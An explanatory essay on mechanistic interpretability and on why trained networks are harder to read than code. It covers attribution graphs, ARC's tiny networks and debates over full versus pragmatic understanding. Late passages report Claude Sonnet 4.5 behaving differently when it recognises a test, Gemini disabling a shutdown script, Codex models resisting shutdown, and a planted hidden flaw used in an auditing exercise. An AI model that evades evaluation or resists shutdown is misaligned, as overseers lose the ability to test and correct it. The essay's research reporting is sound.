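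Another graph showed the model planning a rhyme. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

Even a short prompt produces a very large graph, with about a hundred active features at each token and edges that can number in the millions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

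A score from McCabe's formula (edges − nodes + 2) would mean little for an attribution graph, though one with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges would score 19,702. The edges in a control-flow graph are alternatives that a program follows one at a time, whereas all the edges in an attribution graph act at once and their effects add up. The number of edges also depends on how heavily researchers prune the graph, and each graph covers only one prompt.

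Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said when it announced the research that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

The substitute may also reach the right answer by a different route. A transcoder feature can write to many later layers, so two consecutive steps in the original model can become two separate one-step contributions with the same total. The pressure to keep few features active can favour this. Researchers have seen it in a toy model whose true circuit they knew, and the resulting graph looked simpler than the real computation. Interventions like the California one offer some protection because they change the original model and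 observe what it does.

### Measuring the size of the explanation

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to find structure, and any count is a by-product. Others have directly measured or minimized the size of the explanation, though so far on much smaller networks.

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one such method in 2025, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It divides the weights instead of the activations:

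weights = component 1 + component 2 + … + component C

Each component is a full set of weights, most of them zero. The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, each input needs as few of them as possible, and each component is as simple as possible. Together, these goals approximate finding the shortest description of what the network does.

In the triangle network, the table W has three columns, one for each feature. We can write W as the sum of three tables that each keep one column and set the others to zero. A text about rain then needs only the first table, and each table is about as simple as a table can be. No other division would do as well at reproducing W while using few tables per text and keeping each one simple.

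Braun and colleagues' method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including one that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues published a more robust version, which randomly switches off the components an input supposedly doesn't need and checks that the output stays the same. They applied it to networks that were only slightly larger. This approach is useful for measuring complexity mainly because the components have to account for the network's actual weights, whereas an autoencoder can leave out a third of the activations.

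The second approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. In November 2025, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers described transformers trained with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They tested these models on 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. They then counted the edges, meaning the non-zero weights, in that part.

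On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones the researchers found in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. So the number of edges a task needs depends on how training distributed the work, not only on the task, just as two programmers can write the same function with very different amounts of code. The researchers had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the roughly one trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4.

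A third measure is the length of a proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues reported in 2024 on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. One method that always works is to run the network on every possible list and count the correct answers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. This proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

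Someone who understands how the network works can write a shorter proof. For instance, if the network always gives more attention to larger numbers, the proof can cover whole groups of lists at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees.

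But the shorter proofs also guaranteed less. A trained network has many small irregularities that seem to have no pattern, and a short proof has to allow for their worst case. A hundred random errors of 0.01 each would typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel, but a proof that doesn't track their signs has to allow for a total of 1.0. A line-by-line proof that an ordinary program finds the maximum of a list has no such errors to account for, and it holds for lists of any length.

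Proof length is the most demanding of these measures, since a proof can't leave anything out. In principle, it is also the easiest to apply to both neural networks and conventional software. Software engineers prove things about programs too, such as that a sorting routine works, and the lengths of those proofs can be measured in the same way. For a large language model, the first difficulty is stating what to prove, because nobody has a precise definition of a correct answer to most prompts.

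### How much of a model has been covered

The share of a model that a dictionary covers depends on how coverage is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-4 with their autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Earlier researchers had compared such a loss with the loss after setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of the predictive performance lost when the activations were set to zero.

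Setting a whole layer to zero ruins the model's predictions, though, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the autoencoder in place. It would take 10 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4. The 16 million features seem to have missed the last improvements in loss, which are small but take most of the training.

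Ameisen and colleagues carried out a stricter test on an experimental 18-layer model. They replaced the neurons in all the layers with 10 million transcoder features and left out the error nodes. The most likely next token stayed the same for 50 per cent of the prompts. They had excluded tokens that the original model predicted easily, so the share over all text might be higher.

Another estimate comes from checking for features that represent particular things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, which are much better known than most of the streets.

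Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model contained, and weren't sure this was the right question. They thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short", even for the single layer they had studied. Finding the rest with the same method, in every layer, would have taken more computation than training the model. The 12 million live features aren't a lower limit on the model's complexity, since some of them may be a single property split into eleven features.

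## Why trained networks are harder to read than code

Anyone with a model's weights can see every number in it, yet researchers have identified only a fraction of what those numbers do. Software can present a similar problem. Companies usually sell a program as a binary, a file of numeric instructions compiled from the source code. Someone who has only the binary, such as an analyst studying a virus, has to work backwards from those instructions to learn how the program works. This is called reverse engineering. Mechanistic interpretability, research that traces features and circuits, tries to do the same with neural networks.

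### Weights as a compiled program

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the comparison in June 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He matched the parts like this:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Network architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

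Comparing networks with software shows why it helps to look inside a model instead of only testing it. A prompt of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, so nobody could try them all. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test, but programmers can read the code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the program might do. Olah argues that a network's weights are also a finite description, which people could use in the same way if they learned to read them. He had once hoped that studying realistic inputs would be enough, but those also vary in too many ways. For example, any object might enter a photograph from any side.

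You can't interpret an instruction such as y = x + 5 until you know what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so you can't interpret it until you know what both represent. A binary has usually lost its variable names, so a reverse engineer has to work out which pieces of memory belong together and what each one holds. In a compiled version of the function that counts exam passes, one location starts at zero and goes up by one whenever a comparison succeeds, so it must be a count of something, even if the name "passes" is gone.

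Reverse engineers can infer what a memory location in a compiled program represents because it holds one value at a time. Processors handle memory in bytes, which encourages compilers to keep each value in its own place. Activation functions have a similar effect on networks, since they act on one neuron at a time and so make it useful for a feature to line up with a neuron. But networks often represent several features with the same neurons at once, which is called superposition. Binaries have no real counterpart to this, because a compiler may reuse a location for several variables, but only one after another.

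Olah thinks having meaningful variables matters more than modularity. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". If researchers could find the right features in a network, each weight would connect two things they understood, and they could read the weights one at a time.

### What the analogy leaves out

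A binary is compiled from source code that someone wrote to do a job. A calendar program has to handle leap years, so a reverse engineer can look for code that checks whether the year is divisible by 4, with the exceptions for centuries. A network that answers questions about dates might contain that rule, a list of memorized years, or some mixture that works most of the time. Nobody intended any of these, so there is no design to recover. There is also no specification to determine whether a particular step is a bug. If the network answers that 1900 was a leap year, every step may be doing what training rewarded even though the answer is wrong.

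The network also has no enforced boundaries between its parts. A function in a program normally affects the rest of the program through its return value or through memory it shares with other code, and the compiler can list most of these connections. The layers of a transformer all add to the same vectors, and training can create dependencies between any parts of the network.

Code seems to be readable mainly because of its form, whoever or whatever wrote it. Claude wrote nearly all of the Rust version of Bun, and people can still read it because it has names, functions and tests. Nothing in training pushes a network toward that form, because the loss doesn't reward it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead attributes the difference between networks and code to who made the decisions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he writes that an ordinary program does something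 because a person specifically programmed it in, whereas AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Olah, with developers choosing the conditions they grow in.

Networks are in one respect easier to study than a lot of software. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, the person running a network can see every neuron and connection, and which neurons respond to a question. They can also change any value and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged. A debugger allows this for a small program, but a service running on thousands of machines depends on timing and other people's requests, and may never be in the same state twice.

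### The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscientists would love to have that kind of access to a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked how much it would help them, using a processor that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had removed the casing from 6502 chips, photographed the silicon and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation could run old video games and record the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

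Electrical engineering students learn how a microprocessor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Would the standard methods of neuroscience lead to this description?

Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall could still draw their first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for only one of the games. These are parts of general-purpose circuits that only one game happened to depend on while starting up, so it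 would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

The other methods also found patterns but didn't explain how the chip works. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light, though the transistors shown in the paper had no direct connection with brightness. Reducing all the activity to six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them explains little about how the chip computes. A method for inferring which regions influence which others got some connections right but missed an obvious one.

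Complete data was not enough to understand the chip, and Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They think they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, had a theory that led them to look for adders, or used methods that search for a hierarchy. They also warn against generalizing too readily from processors to brains. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that a chip is known to consist of modules, while nobody knows whether the brain can be summarized that way. It is also unknown whether a language model can be summarized as a set of modules.

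Interpretability researchers use several of the same methods and have had some of the same trouble. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a study of BERT, an earlier language model. Researchers collected the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different set of texts, the neuron responded most strongly to a quite different kind of sentence.

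However, the chip is an imperfect stand-in for a trained network. The 6502 can run any game, and the game itself is in the cartridge, so no transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong. A language model's inference code is more like the chip and its weights are more like the cartridge, so the weights could well contain something specifically about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can also run the kind of experiment Jonas and Kording wanted. For example, swapping Texas for California inside Claude tested a prediction about what a particular part did.

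### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing for AI Frontiers, doubt that better methods will be enough to make large networks understandable. They see these networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part has. Weather is similar, and meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, such a large model would probably not have been needed. A shorter explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

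A large neural network almost certainly can't be explained in a paragraph, but neither can the Linux kernel, and programmers manage by reading the part they need. Chris Olah warned against expecting a short explanation of a network, and thought that understanding one would be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. Even if the whole model has no short explanation, a short explanation of one of its answers can be correct.

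The weather example doesn't quite rule out understanding networks, since meteorologists know a great deal about pressure and fronts. Even the textbook account of the 6502 processor mostly ignores individual transistors. Understanding networks depends on whether they can be described more simply at a higher level, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think they can. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

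Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research, calling the returns from a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures is fair, but it leaves out the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier.

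### When 432 parameters are too many

If size were the main obstacle, small networks would be easy to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization, has tested this with ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A programmer can do that in two lines of Python:

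```
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(range(len(xs)), key=lambda i: xs[i])[-2]
```

A function can find the position of the second-largest number in a list by sorting the positions by their numbers and returning the second to last. ARC's networks for this task read the list one number at a time, updating a few ReLU neurons with the same weights at each step. The network for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC explained this error rate and calculated it from the weights, without testing the network on examples.

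ARC's standard for "full understanding" is unusually precise. It counts, in bits, how surprising the facts in an explanation are, and adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. For the 10-parameter network:

- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, take 14 bits
- four comparisons of which of two numbers is larger take 4 bits
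- two near-equalities, each to about one part in 2,048, take 22 bits

The remaining surprise is close to zero, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC counts the network as fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection training needed to find such good weights, and it thinks the network plausibly meets that standard. An explanation that took many more bits would be closer to a list of coincidences.

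ARC thinks it more or less understands a 32-parameter network for lists of three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. This gave ARC enough insight to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC still can't predict the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as it can by testing the network on random lists.

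Few programmers would ask for that much before saying they understood a piece of code. Small networks may also be unusually hard to interpret, since each neuron has to serve several purposes. Even so, ARC's result is a problem for anyone hoping to understand a large model completely, because large language models can do these tasks easily. Bau Lab, a research group, offers similar networks as monthly challenges on its *Mech Interp Puzzles* page, including one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

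### Diagnosis and partial understanding

People also mean different things by "understanding" a model. ARC wants an account that predicts accuracy, while Amodei mainly wants to find faults. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers' help to clarify its concepts.

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably reveals problems such as a tendency to deceive. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He considers the work urgent because he thinks far more powerful systems may arrive before interpretability is ready. He argues that external testing isn't enough because a deceptive model's outputs would conceal the problems being tested for.

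This goal doesn't require full reverse engineering, since a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the patient thinks. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the MRI metaphor supports their approach better than his, because an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active and doesn't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

Amodei cites as evidence an experiment in which one group deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks highly of this kind of experiment, but notes that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search for documents that would not exist for a flaw nobody planted.

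Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Its leader, Neel Nanda, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends instead that researchers choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first, and judge their understanding by whether it helps solve the problem.

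The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognizing that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did this without anything close to a complete account of the model, and the simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused the bad behaviour as well as revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this but recommends checking for it.

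In another case, Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing to examine its activations, that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. That explanation was specific to Gemini, though, and other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

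A critic commenting on the DeepMind essay objects that this approach discourages the curiosity behind fundamental discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team allows for more ambitious work but wants it to succeed on practical tasks too. This seems reasonable for a company trying to make its next model safer, though it could lead researchers to drop work that needs ten years to produce results.

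A footnote in the essay discusses why partial understanding works. The team thinks a network contains some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. Most successes have come from the readable part. That fits ARC's experience with the 432-parameter network, and it makes Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases more serious. According to *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, Nanda doesn't expect anyone to understand enough of these messy rules to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

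The *MIT Technology Review* article with the San Francisco-sized printout called people who work like this "the new biologists" and compared the models they study to aliens. Biologists knew that the heart pumps blood long before anyone could explain a heart cell. Their methods also produced the misleading result about the Donkey Kong transistors, but researchers can run experiments on a model that biologists can't run on an animal. They can restore the model to exactly the state it was in a minute ago, change one part and watch what happens, as often as necessary.

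### Understanding a codebase in parts

If understanding a system means knowing every part of it, nobody understands large programs or large models. Reading the Linux kernel's 41.6 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take nearly six years of working days, and the early lines would have changed long before the reader finished.

Programmers can maintain large programs because they can usually understand a part when they need to. Suppose a laptop's touchpad stops working after the computer wakes from sleep. A programmer can search for the touchpad driver by name, find the function that runs on waking, and follow the calls it makes. The saved history shows who last changed the function and often why. She can ignore the kernel's six million lines for AMD's graphics chips. This works most of the time, although one part of the kernel can overwrite another's memory by mistake,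 and bugs that depend on timing can come from almost anywhere.

When a model gives the wrong capital for a country, a researcher can't look up the error in an index or ask an author about it. Researchers can try to trace the computation for one prompt, but this takes hours and often fails. The result may not hold for a reworded question, as happened with the language model Chinchilla. Nothing in the network marks which parts are safe to ignore. Disabling a part can also mislead, because the rest of the network sometimes compensates, which makes the part look less important than it was. In ordinary code, deleting a function the program needs normally breaks something.

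The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested in 2002 that people understand a system when they can fix it. By that test, people understand code much better than trained networks. Bun's developers fixed the 19 known bugs from the translation, although Sumner had not read all the new code. Developers can also correct a model's behaviour by training it further or steering its activations, but this is more like giving a patient a drug than replacing a faulty part, and they then have to test widely for side effects.

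The contrast between trained networks and code is weaker for the behaviour of whole systems. An engineer may understand each of ten services and still be unable to predict what happens when one slows down and the other nine keep sending it requests. No one programmed that failure in, contrary to what Amodei's description of ordinary software suggests. Companies learn about such failures by testing and monitoring, which is also how they learn most of what they know about language models.

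Understanding a part on demand is therefore currently harder in a trained network than in code. Better tools could narrow the gap. Researchers already use language models to label features automatically, and these labels serve roughly as the missing variable names. With reliable labels, looking up how a model handles capitals might become a bit like searching source code for a driver. Readers would still need to ask how much of the answer came from activity that the labelled features leave out. That question rarely arises with source code, because it contains the whole program.
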